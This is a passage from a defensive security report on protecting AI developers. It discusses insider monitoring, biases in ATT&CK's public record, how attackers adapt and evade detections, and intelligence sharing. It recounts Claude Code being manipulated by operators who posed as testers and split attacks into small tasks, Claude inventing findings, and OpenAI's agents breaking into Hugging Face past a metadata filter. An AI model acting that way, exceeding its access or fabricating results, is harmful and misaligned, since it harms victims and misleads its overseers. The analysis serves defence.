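More monitoring might improve the test, but it harms employees. A company that tracks debts, illness or family trouble gives people a reason to hide problems it could have helped with. Monitoring also affects staff who want to report wrongdoing, because an engineer who collects documents to show a regulator that a model is unsafe will look much like a thief in the logs. The developer should publish what it monitors and give people outside the security team the power to review such cases.

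A company that narrows its list of suspects by nationality could miss many insiders. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from a country that worries the developer, and that they are four times as likely as the others to be insiders, an invented figure chosen to favour profiling. Suspecting only those 1,000 would, on average, miss half of the five insiders and put more than 997 innocent people under suspicion. A foreign government that knew about the policy could also recruit someone from outside that group.

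A rule can also profile people without mentioning nationality. An indicator for frequent trips to China would mostly flag staff with family or business there. It might have flagged Ding, who spent five months in China during the period of the uploads. But an alert on uploads to personal accounts would have been more direct, and it would apply to everyone.

Courts have also seen the effects of suspicion based on nationality. In 2021, a judge acquitted Professor Anming Hu of every charge in a case under the "China Initiative", a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). In Ding's case, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he upheld the theft convictions and rejected Ding's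 claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

A fair investigation starts with the act, so the first reviewer can examine the files, the destination and the project without seeing the employee's name or nationality. If the copying still looks wrong, investigators should preserve the logs and suspend the relevant access before asking for an explanation, so that a guilty employee can't use the delay. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work, which could have been true of someone else, and investigators could have checked it against his upload history. A cleared employee should get full access back and a written statement that the matter is closed, and the alert should not count against them if the test flags them again.

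## What public reporting leaves out

The details of Linwei Ding's uploads are public because prosecutors put him on trial. If Google had quietly dismissed him, nobody outside the company could have matched what he did to ATT&CK techniques. Most of the evidence in ATT&CK comes from public accounts, usually security companies' reports. The catalogue therefore has a visibility bias, favouring techniques that somebody has detected and published.

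### From an act to an entry

Suppose an intruder uses a training job's permissions to read a checkpoint. Five things have to happen before that act can support an entry in ATT&CK:

1. The act occurs.
2. Someone detects it, which requires a log of the read and a person or rule that notices it.
3. Someone investigates and works out how the intruder did it.
4. Someone publishes the findings. This could be the victim, its security supplier, a court or a journalist.
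5. MITRE accepts the account as evidence.

In its design paper, MITRE (2020) acknowledges that the "vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly". Other incidents are never discovered, so the share of all incidents that become public must be smaller still.

MITRE excludes more when it decides what to accept into ATT&CK. It builds its profiles of attacker groups from open sources it considers reputable and refuses leaked or classified information. It is more flexible about techniques, for which it considers private reports, circumstantial signs that attackers are using a method, and published red-team research, as well as public reports of real use. A technique can therefore enter the catalogue without a publicly reported victim, but MITRE has to decide case by case whether the evidence is good enough.

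Details also get lost between published reports and ATT&CK. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) searched 920 reports that ATT&CK cites as sources. Only 122 gave technique numbers, but these named 470 different techniques for 63 groups, whereas ATT&CK listed only 451 across all 152 of its groups. Software doesn't yet solve this problem. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) notes that automated extraction of techniques from single reports has reached an F1 score of at most 72.5%, a measure that penalises both missed techniques and false ones. A team that overlooks a technique may not choose the controls that address it.

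Even a publicly reported attack can take months to appear in ATT&CK. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an attacker who used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) was discussing Dragos' findings by 12 May. MITRE added a campaign that appears to cover the same case on 13 October, more than seven months after the intrusions ended.

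### How filtering can reverse a ranking

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar series of filters for public databases of AI failures, and warns that the biases at each stage multiply. For an attack technique, the arithmetic is:

published count = true use × chance of detection × chance of publication once detected

The last term includes investigation and acceptance. Here is an invented example with 100 intrusions:

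| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that use it | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of detection | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of publication once detected | 62.5% | 25% |
| Share of uses published | 50% | 5% |
| Published uses | 20 | 3 |

In published counts, technique A looks almost seven times as common as B, although attackers use B 50% more often. A team that relies on those counts would buy a control for A, even though a control that stops half of all uses would stop 30 uses of B and only 20 of A.

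A team that knew the publication rates could divide B's three published uses by 5% to estimate 60 total uses. But nobody knows these rates. If the team guessed 10% instead of 5%, it would estimate 30 uses and still rank B below A. Small counts also vary by luck. If each of B's 60 uses has an independent 5% chance of being published, there is about a 5% chance that none of them will be.

In this example, B ranks low partly because defenders rarely detect it. A ranking based on published reports can therefore lead a developer to prioritize attacks that the industry already catches fairly well. The same bias affects the prevalence scores used to rank techniques.

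### Which victims get a report

Security companies publish many of their threat reports to attract customers. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that this motive determines which attacks the public hears about. They expected companies to favour attacks with an unusual method, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker, and to neglect attacks on civil society groups, which can rarely afford expensive security products.

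"A Tale of Two Cybers" examines 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the security companies' reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Nobody knows the true share of attacks that targeted civil society, so the 13% alone doesn't prove that companies under-reported them.

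The evidence on APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, is more persuasive. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of its phishing campaigns, second only to governments, and 36% in another, second only to the military. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. Maschmeyer and his co-authors accept that independent centres are biased too, since many set out to study attacks on civil society.

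A security company would have good reason to publish a report of an attack on an AI developer, because the victim is prominent. However, the developer may be the company's client and can ask it to keep quiet. A report of the standard example would also make a poor advertisement, because an intruder who uses a stolen session and a training job's own permissions does nothing especially unusual. Such an attack could therefore go unpublished.

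### What the counts measure

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Sightings project avoids the publication filter by collecting detections directly from security companies and their customers. Its second round covers more than 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023 and includes 173 of the 201 techniques then in Enterprise ATT&CK. The 15 most common techniques account for 82% of the sightings.

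Manufacturing had twice as many sightings as any other sector. This surprised the analysts, who had expected either a more even spread or more sightings from the sectors that threat reports usually cover. The result suggests that published reports can mislead readers about who gets attacked, though it may also depend on which companies supplied the data.

Data collected directly still leaves out what defenders don't detect. Scheduled Task/Job was the most common technique in the first round but didn't reach the top 15 in the second. Attackers may have used it less, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that such changes may reflect what defenders can detect more than what attackers do. Software produced most of the labels, and nobody checked them by hand. The vast majority of the data also came from Windows machines, while AI developers mostly train their models on Linux. MITRE's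 design paper notes the same imbalance toward Windows in reports about persistent attackers.

ATT&CK's records of groups are narrower than its reputation might suggest. Saha and colleagues compared version 15.1 with Malpedia, another public collection of threat information:

| | ATT&CK v15.1 | Malpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 152 | 800 |
| Software entries | 794 | 3,367 |
| Addresses of source reports | 930 | 15,699 |

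They also found that 388 of ATT&CK's 839 techniques and sub-techniques (46.3%), including those for phones and industrial systems, had no link to any group. Groups may still use them, since Malpedia's reports named 248 techniques that ATT&CK hadn't linked to any group. A developer that plans from group profiles alone could leave out almost half of the catalogue because ATT&CK doesn't link those techniques to a group.

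Even a larger collection depends on a few publishers. Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, studied 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023, about half of them from 15 sources. The United States, India and South Korea were among the most frequent targets, and a few groups, including APT28 and APT29, accounted for a large share of the reported attacks. The collection has 207 reports for 2020 but only 74 for 2023. These counts depend on what was published, so they are not enough to conclude that state-linked attacks fell by nearly two thirds, or that these countries were attacked most and these groups were the most active.

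Different publishers may also track different attackers. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites a finding that two leading paid intelligence services overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on the threat actors they tracked. This could mean that paid services add little coverage, as the paper argues, or equally that each service covers a different fraction of a much larger population of attackers, in which case a second service might add a good deal.

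### Why compulsory reporting doesn't fill the gap

Laws can require victims to report attacks, but what regulators learn depends on how the law defines an incident. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, asked British regulators for the incidents reported to them in 2024 under rules for essential services, and identified 30 cybersecurity incidents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in its own reporting year. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of victims, so unfiled reports alone don't explain the difference.

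The two sources also differ in the kinds of attack they include. In the advisories that the US agency CISA chose to publish, 36% of attacks concerned espionage. All five of the cyberattacks that met the reporting threshold for healthcare in England were ransomware. The British rules mainly cover incidents that seriously affect the continuity of a service. Ransomware can close a hospital's computer systems, but a spy who copies files may not interrupt anything, and a thief who copies model weights wouldn't either.

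Reports to regulators can also leave out the information defenders most need. The English health department held no data on how the ransomware attackers got in, and the water regulator for England and Wales refused to release even broad categories of attack, citing national security. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator, so it has to exclude private companies. One of these is OpenAI, which the paper's data links to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

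### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

A breach at OpenAI shows how long an intrusion at an AI developer can stay private. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's AI technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI.

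OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but didn't tell the public or law enforcement. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* says they didn't tell law enforcement because the breach was limited in scope. The public learned of it more than 14 months later, on 4 July 2024, when the *New York Times* published an account from two people familiar with the incident, as Reuters reported the next day.

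OpenAI may have had sensible reasons to stay quiet, since publicity can help other attackers. But other developers lost more than a year in which they could have checked their own internal forums.

The press accounts that eventually appeared describe what the hacker took but not how the hacker got in, so little of the breach can be mapped to ATT&CK. MITRE tells its analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless a source reports it or the attack could not have happened any other way. The breach is good evidence that someone wanted an AI developer's secrets, but another developer can't use it to decide whether to improve its logins, its forum software or its checks on staff.

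### What is probably missing about AI developers

Version 20 of Enterprise ATT&CK contains 57 campaigns. MITRE's release notes highlight two new ones, the attacks on US water utilities and the breach of the Mexican government. Neither was an attack on an AI developer, though the attacker in the Mexican case used commercial AI.

If none of the 57 entries had an AI company as the victim, that would prove little about how often AI developers are attacked. Suppose attackers broke into AI developers 30 times in three years and each intrusion independently had a 3% chance of becoming public. There would be a 40% chance that none became public (0.97^30). Even a public intrusion would get an entry only if MITRE found enough detail in the public accounts to write one.

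The incidents already discussed became public for particular reasons. LiteLLM's malicious releases were on a public package store. Cathedral wanted people to know what its agents had done. Ding and the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder faced criminal charges. An intrusion with no such feature is more likely to stay private, and four kinds seem especially likely to be missing:

- Intrusions that the victim handles itself. Breach-notification laws often concern personal data, so a theft of research notes or weights may create no duty to tell the public.
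- Break-ins at cloud providers. A developer that rents its cluster can't see most of the provider's internal logs, and may learn of an intrusion there only if the provider tells it.
- Physical and hardware attacks. Someone who alters a server before delivery may leave nothing in the developer's logs.
- Covert state operations. These attackers try hard to avoid detection, and an intelligence agency that discovers one may classify the evidence, which MITRE then can't use in a group's profile.

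This list is partly guesswork. A lack of reports is equally consistent with a hidden attack and with no attack at all, so a developer shouldn't assume that every gap in the catalogue reflects a hidden attack.

### Whether a biased list is still good enough

A supporter of ATT&CK could reply that a biased catalogue still lists things attackers have done. One published case is enough to show that a technique works, even if many other cases go unreported. A security team has limited time and would be foolish to ignore proven attacks while imagining new ones.

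I think this reply is right about what to include. It is a good reason to take an ATT&CK entry such as Steal Web Session Cookie seriously even if nobody knows how common the theft is. Many unpublished attacks probably also use published techniques, since an intruder who can log in with a stolen session has little reason to invent a harder method.

The reply doesn't justify using published counts to set priorities, or treating a technique as safe because the catalogue omits it. It also overstates what "known to work" means. The techniques worked against victims that eventually noticed them, often on Windows networks. Methods that nobody noticed are a greater threat to a developer, and the catalogue is least likely to include them.

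### Three ways to correct for the gaps

A developer can add other kinds of evidence, each with its own errors:

| Source | What it adds | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own incidents | Attacks that nobody published | Misses whatever its logs miss, and rests on few cases |
| Expert judgement | Private or classified experience | Outsiders can't check it, and experts may all have read the same reports |
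| Reasoning from the asset | Attacks that nobody has seen | Includes attacks that nobody would try, and misses routes that nobody thought of |

A developer's own incident data is the most relevant, because it comes from the systems it has to protect. People who investigate incidents also tend to see more techniques. Cyentia found that managed service and incident response companies reported two to three times as many techniques as sources that used only automated data or public reports. But a single developer will have few serious cases. If none of 20 investigated intrusions used a technique, its true share of intrusions could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05). Sharing incident data privately with other developers would enlarge the sample.

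AI developers also have records of how people misuse their models, such as the Anthropic records that Guru and colleagues mapped to ATT&CK. These include attacks that no victim has made public, but they cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its models, so they may over-represent careless ones.

Experts can take account of operations they aren't free to describe. This is useful when assessing the most capable states, but RAND's experts also disagreed most about those states. A developer should ask each expert for a separate estimate before any group discussion, and record which estimates rest on direct experience.

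Reasoning from the asset starts with what a thief must do, such as reading the weights and sending them out, whether or not any report has described it. Embrace The Red's *Survivorship Bias and Red Teaming* makes the related argument that experienced red teams should look for new ways past the controls, because ATT&CK excludes undisclosed behaviour by design. However, a team can always imagine more attacks than it has the resources to defend against.

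A technique that leaves few traces will look rare in both the developer's own incidents and the public catalogue, because both depend on detection, so the developer should be careful when the two agree. Before dropping a technique because of a low count, it should ask whether anyone would have noticed an attack that used it, and whether the victim would have published it. The answer to both is probably no when an attacker reads a checkpoint using a training job's own permissions, so the developer should keep that technique on its list even if the published count is zero.

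## How attackers change after their methods are published

Publishing an attack also tells the attacker what defenders know. Threat-informed defence is based on the claim that this does limited harm. An attacker can replace a server address in minutes but needs much longer to learn a new way of working, so a control aimed at behaviour should stay useful longer than one aimed at an address.

### The Pyramid of Pain

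The usual source for this claim is David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). In February 2013 the security company Mandiant had published a report on APT1, a group it linked to the Chinese military. Bianco noticed that defenders were busy sharing the report's list of domain names but paid little attention to its data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. He ranked the things a defender can detect by how much trouble it causes an attacker to lose them:

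| Level, from the bottom | Example | What the attacker has to do once defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The fingerprint of one malicious file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | The address of a control server | Switch to another address |
| Domain names | A web address that imitates a supplier's | Register and host a new one, then wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
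| Network and host artifacts | An odd label that a scanning tool sends to websites | Work out what gave the tool away, then fix it |
| Tools | A backdoor | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Logging in with stolen credentials | Learn a new way of working |

Bianco thought that if defenders countered enough of an attacker's behaviours, which sit at the top of his Pyramid of Pain, the attacker would have to start from scratch or give up. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders act, because blocking an address does not hinder an attacker who has finished with it.

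Indicators that are harder for attackers to change usually produce more false alarms. A matching file hash is almost never a false alarm, while a rule for suspicious logins will also flag many researchers who log in while on holiday. Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are to change based on experience and gave no measurements, so the ranking needs checking against what attackers have done after their methods were exposed.

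### Three groups before and after exposure

*Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a presentation for Mandiant, describes how APT1 reacted after the company released more than 3,000 indicators late on 18 February 2013. The next day the group abandoned domains, removed backdoors, cleared its working directories and planted new backdoors. Intrusions paused, but a year later Mandiant saw normal levels of activity from the Chinese groups it tracked, with the same targets and techniques. The indicators Mandiant had withheld did not change. The presentation gives no counts, and Mandiant had an interest in showing that its report mattered.

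A second case involves APT29, the group in Russia's foreign intelligence service behind the SolarWinds compromise. In July 2020, officials warned that the group was targeting COVID-19 vaccine developers and exposed two of its custom programs, WellMess and WellMail, according to Nextgov's *US, UK Agencies Warn Russian Hackers Are Adapting Based on Government Advisories* (2021). *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021), published in May 2021 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and three US agencies, says the group appeared to have changed its methods in response. It began using Sliver, an open-source tool made for security testers, probably to keep its access to some existing victims. It also kept using stolen credentials to stay inside valuable targets.

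Attackers sometimes keep even the things that are easy to change. Recorded Future's *Additional Entities Targeted by DarkSide Affiliate, TAG-21; Links to WellMess and Sliver* describes a suspected WellMess server that the company first detected in April 2020. The server was still active in June 2021, more than ten months after the exposure.

The clearest before-and-after record comes from Google, which in May 2025 published details of LOSTKEYS, malware used by the Russian state-sponsored group Star Blizzard. *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) reports that the group was using new malware five days later and that Google had not seen LOSTKEYS since publication. The switch made the group's work harder at first, because its first replacement backdoor was awkward to operate and needed a conspicuous installation of Python. Google saw that backdoor only twice, over two weeks, before the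 group moved to a better one. Nobody outside the group knows how long the new malware had been in development, so five days may be the time it took to deploy something already built.

The three cases look more alike once the kinds of change are separated:

| What could change | APT1, 2013 | APT29, 2020–21 | Star Blizzard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | New backdoors the next day | Sliver at some existing victims | New malware within five days |
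| Procedure | No lasting change reported | Not described in detail | Victims ran the malware through a different Windows program |
| Technique | No lasting change reported | Stolen credentials still in use | Fake "I am not a robot" page kept, part of the execution changed |
| Objective | Same targets | Access to some of the same victims | Intelligence from the same kinds of people |

All three groups replaced tools quickly, and none gave up its objective. Bianco's pyramid puts tactics, techniques and procedures in one layer, although some of them are much easier to replace than others. Star Blizzard, for example, had used PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to start LOSTKEYS, and afterwards got victims to run a file through a different built-in program. ATT&CK lists these two methods under separate techniques, so a change that took at most five days to deploy was partly a change of technique.

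How much a control delays an attacker also depends on which other methods the attacker can already use. Suppose an attacker needs two days to steal a researcher's browser session, three days to steal an access token and 20 days to compromise a software package. Blocking stolen sessions adds only one day, because the attacker can steal a token instead. Blocking both stolen sessions and stolen tokens adds 18 days, because the attacker then has to compromise a package.

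Published cases probably make attackers' techniques look more stable than they are. Google and Mandiant could follow these groups because enough of their behaviour stayed the same. A group that changed everything might look like a new group or go unnoticed.

### Scoring how hard a detection is to evade

Since 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has been developing Summiting the Pyramid, a method that adapts the pyramid to score detection rules. It merges the lower layers and splits the upper ones, which gives five levels.

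The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* applies the method to scheduled tasks, which are programs that Windows runs at set times. Attackers create them to keep access to a machine. The Center's example covers levels 1, 4 and 5, and the entries for levels 2 and 3 follow its definitions:

| Level | What the rule looks for | What gets an attacker past it |
|---|---|---|
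| 1. A value that is easy to change | The task's name | Another name |
| 2. Something core to the attacker's own tool | Text that one attack tool always writes into its tasks | Altering the tool |
| 3. Something core to a tool already on the machine | Use of Windows' own command for creating tasks | Another way of creating the task |
| 4. Something core to some ways of carrying out the technique | The event that Windows records for most new tasks | A method that doesn't produce that event |
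| 5. Something core to the technique | The registry entries that every scheduled task needs | A different technique |

The highest level isn't always best. A level 5 rule would fire for every legitimate task and for other changes in the same part of the registry, so the Center settles for level 4 and then excludes known harmless tasks. It identifies those tasks by the program they run, because an attacker could give a malicious task any approved name.

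In *Summiting the Pyramid*, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) describe a sequence in which the defender first finds signals that appear however the attacker carries out a technique, then picks those most specific to attacks, and only then adds exclusions. Their update also extended the scoring from Windows machines to network traffic.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives rules for detections with more than one signal. If *R* is the level of a signal:

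*R*(A and B) = the lower of *R*(A) and *R*(B)

*R*(A or B) = the higher of *R*(A) and *R*(B)

The first rule holds because an attacker who avoids either signal avoids the alert. This undermines the earlier estimate of the chance that the two-signal alert on checkpoint copies would catch a theft, which assumed an attacker who didn't adapt. If one of the signals is a login from an unfamiliar device, an intruder who works from the researcher's own laptop never triggers the alert, however good the other signal is. The developer could keep the two-signal alert for routine use and add a separate alert for any copy to a machine that has never held a checkpoint.

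The levels are only a ranking, so a rule at level 4 isn't twice as hard to evade as one at level 2. The method also assumes that the logs are trustworthy, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to change them.

### Whether AI makes change cheaper

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run largely through Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

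The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Someone who spends ten minutes reviewing every four hours of Claude's work could supervise 24 such jobs at once.

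One reading of the campaign supports using the catalogues to choose controls. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source testing tools and wrote custom software mainly to connect them to Claude. Guru and colleagues matched the campaign to 30 techniques, a number typical of the medium-risk accounts in their study. All 13,873 actions they recorded across 832 banned accounts fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, and the most common techniques changed little over the year. A control that blocks the use of stolen credentials also works when an AI agent is using them.

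The opposite reading is that speed and variation make published procedures stale sooner. Suppose a company takes 30 days to turn a published report into a working rule:

| What the rule detects | Time until the attacker changes it | Useful life of the rule | Useful life if attackers change twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of malware | 5 days | None | None |
| A procedure | 60 days | 30 days | None |
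| A technique | 365 days | 335 days | About 152 days |

The invented procedure suffers most. Rules for malware were already too late, and rules for techniques still have months of use.

Guru and colleagues' data suggest that attackers do use AI for this kind of change. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools such as malware and 65% to disguise files or code, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. Writing a replacement tool is mostly programming, which AI now does well, so blocking attackers at the "tools" layer of the pyramid probably causes them much less trouble than it used to. AI can also explain an unfamiliar technique or carry it out, which weakens Bianco's argument that learning new behaviour takes the most time.

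Anthropic's account of the Claude campaign doesn't cover what the group did after it was exposed, so it can't settle how attackers change once their methods are published. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Newer models are much more capable and can act faster than people can respond to alarms, as happened at Hugging Face.

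MITRE has started to catalogue this kind of activity. Version 19 of ATT&CK added the Claude campaign in April 2026, about five months after Anthropic's report. According to the security company SCYTHE, the same release added techniques such as "Query Public AI Services". Version 20 added the Mexican government campaign and more AI-related techniques, including the two prompt-injection entries. In June, between the two releases, Guru and colleagues pointed out that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack and decides where to go next. Such an entry would help analysts describe these attacks, but the developer would still have to stop the individual steps.

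Each reading seems right about different controls. A developer should expect rules for particular tools and procedures to go out of date sooner than they used to. It has less reason to worry that this will happen to controls on steps no attacker can avoid, such as reading the weights and moving them outside the company.

### What to publish, and when

Publication helps defenders even after the attacker has changed methods. A developer can search its old logs for an address the attacker no longer uses and discover an intrusion from three months ago. Public reports also reach small companies that nobody would have warned privately.

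Published warnings reach attackers as easily as defenders. The NCSC says that APT29 tries to exploit newly publicised software flaws quickly, and lists 11 that it had used. The group's move to Sliver shows another danger. If a warning reaches intruders before their victims have removed them, the intruders have time to install something else. Essner observed that the unreleased indicators stayed the same, which is a good argument for holding some back.

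A developer that has investigated an attack could divide its findings like this:

| Finding | Reasonable release |
|---|---|
| The general behaviour and the control that stopped it | Public, as soon as the facts are clear |
| Addresses and files used by an intruder who is still active | Victims first, then the public once they have removed the intruder |
| A software flaw without a patch | The supplier first, then the public after a patch or a fixed deadline |
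| Working attack code | Only people who need it to test a repair |
| The developer's own alert thresholds and exclusions | Not public |

The last row follows advice from the Center's analysts, who assume that attackers have read the many public detection rules. They recommend that an organisation keep its exclusions private, because an attacker could use them to avoid detection.

Any delay in publishing should have an end date, or it can become a way to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the Claude campaign, notified affected organisations and authorities, and published in November, about two months after detecting it. It had been banning accounts as it found them, so the operators already knew something had gone wrong. Waiting longer would have hidden little from them and left other possible targets uninformed.

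Anthropic also says it wants to give defenders its most powerful tools first. Restricting release this way is reasonable when defenders need time to fix the flaws a tool can find. It works less well for people outside the chosen group, who could include the maintainers of a small package that every AI developer installs.

### Controls that hold when the technique changes

The best design rule in these cases is to remove a standing privilege where possible instead of trying to detect its misuse. For example, the 2021 advisory describes how APT29 compromised a certificate issued by the email security company Mimecast, which let the group take over a Mimecast application at some customers. By default, that application had full access to every mailbox in the organisation, so the intruders could read any of them without gaining further rights.

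The NCSC warns that such attacks will always be difficult to detect. It suggests watching for unusual volumes of email access or unusual network addresses, but notes that the group often used servers in the victim's own country. Limiting the application to a few mailboxes would have protected the others from it, whichever server or tool the group used.

The invented developer has a similar problem with its backup program, which can read every checkpoint. The developer could have the program copy encrypted checkpoints without giving it the key. An intruder who took over the program would then get only files they couldn't decrypt, whatever technique they had used. Recovery would be slower, because someone else would have to supply the key.

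Some privileges, such as a training job's access to its own checkpoints, can't be removed and still need the limits on code and destinations described earlier. The developer should also defend against related techniques together. If it binds browser sessions to a device but leaves access tokens usable anywhere, an attacker can get around the control in a day by using tokens instead, as in the earlier example.

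To find out how long a control is likely to last, the developer can give its testers a full description of it and ask them to get round it. They could repeat a failed attack with a new tool, then a new procedure, then a different technique:

| Control | After a new tool | After a new procedure | After a different technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on a known malicious file | Fails | Holds only if the file is the same | Holds only if the file is the same |
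| Alert when a session appears on a second device | Holds | Fails if the attacker works from the researcher's laptop | Fails against a stolen token that needs no session |
| Rule that a job can read only its own checkpoints | Holds | Holds | Holds unless the attacker controls that job or can change the rule |
| Cap on outbound data | Holds | Holds for large files, but not for code or keys | Fails if the provider copies the data internally |

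The cap and the storage rule don't depend on secrecy, so Anthropic lost little by announcing its own limits on outbound data in 2025. An alert threshold does depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows the number can stay just below it.

Removed privileges also tend to get restored. An engineer may restore the backup program's access to the key during an emergency and forget to remove it, or an intruder with administrator rights may restore it. The developer should therefore require two people to approve restoring the access, and should set an alarm that goes off whenever it is restored. An intruder who wants to read the weights through the backup program must first restore that access, whatever tools they use.

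## Sharing threat intelligence among AI developers

A developer that doesn't want to alert an attacker by publishing its findings can warn other developers privately. They install many of the same packages and run similar clusters, so one company's investigation may help another. How much it helps depends on what the victim shares and how soon. Suppose a thief has stolen a credential from a training node:

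| What the victim could share | Example | Rough useful life |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator | The internet address from which the thief used the credential | Hours to weeks |
| A detection | A search for node credentials in use outside the cluster | Months, until the logs or the thief's procedure change |
| A technique | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) | Years |
| An incident account | How the thief reached the node and which controls failed | Years, but it may take weeks to write |

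Indicators lose the most value when sharing is delayed. If an attacker changes servers every five days, a warning that takes lawyers two days to approve and recipients another day to load will protect those recipients for only two days. Such a warning would have helped even less against the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with control traffic that moved between public services. Blocking the address of a sandbox that no longer exists is useless, and few AI developers could block the public services, since one of them was Hugging Face.

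### A stolen credential as a STIX record

STIX is a standard machine-readable format for threat intelligence, maintained by the standards body OASIS. A STIX record is a set of objects. Each has a type, a unique identifier and the times when its author created and last changed it. A record of the stolen credential could have five:

1. An attack pattern: an intruder in a container fetches the node's credentials from the metadata service. It carries the ATT&CK number T1552.005.
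2. An indicator: someone uses the node's role from a particular internet address. It is valid from 12 to 19 March, and the author's confidence is 80 out of 100.
3. A course of action: block containers from the metadata service, and replace the node's credentials.
4. A relationship: the indicator *indicates* the attack pattern.
5. A relationship: the course of action *mitigates* the attack pattern.

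The relationships are separate objects, so another company can add a relationship without changing the original record. If it thinks the indicator points to a different technique, it can link the indicator to that technique, and readers can see both opinions. It can also add a "sighting" to record when it saw the same indicator. Each object has a marking that specifies how widely recipients may share it.

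The indicator's pattern can be written in STIX's own language or in another, such as Sigma, so companies can also exchange detection rules this way. The course of action is only text, so an engineer still has to read it and make the change.

TAXII, the usual way to transport STIX records, is a set of rules for requesting and sending them over an encrypted web connection. A server holds collections of records, and each member's software checks at intervals for new ones. The server's owner can give each member different permissions, so six developers might share one collection while three of them use another for an active investigation. TAXII doesn't check whether an indicator is correct, so a developer shouldn't let incoming records block traffic automatically until it has checked how reliable their author is.

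### What a technique number leaves out

A recipient that sees the ATT&CK ID T1552.005 can look up its own controls, tests and gaps for that technique in minutes, even if the victim uses different software. A group of developers can also use the ID to count how many of them have encountered the same technique.

But the number doesn't identify the procedure. At Hugging Face, a filter stopped the agents' first attempt to reach the metadata service, but a later attempt from a compromised worker succeeded. Both attempts fit T1552.005. If one developer had seen only the first attempt and another only the second, they would have reported the same number and drawn opposite conclusions about whether their controls worked.

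Analysts can also label the same intrusion differently. Elastic and Hatagale, for example, gave one intrusion mostly different labels. A useful record therefore needs the ATT&CK version, a sentence describing the procedure, the log that showed it, and the control that stopped it or failed to stop it.

### Linking the findings of July 2026

The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
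|---|---|---|
| 5 July | | Finds that someone has taken over Artifactory, the software that supplies packages to its test environment |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack its systems | Its tests continue |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, with no attacker identified | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Gets an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory and begins stopping the tests |
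| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials OpenAI found | Recognises that the incidents are probably the same |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The date of the first contact is uncertain. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. Either way, the companies were in touch at least three days before they made the connection.

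OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face added that the same account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation.

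Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July outlined the intruders' methods but included none of these details. They would not all have been equally useful to OpenAI on 17 July:

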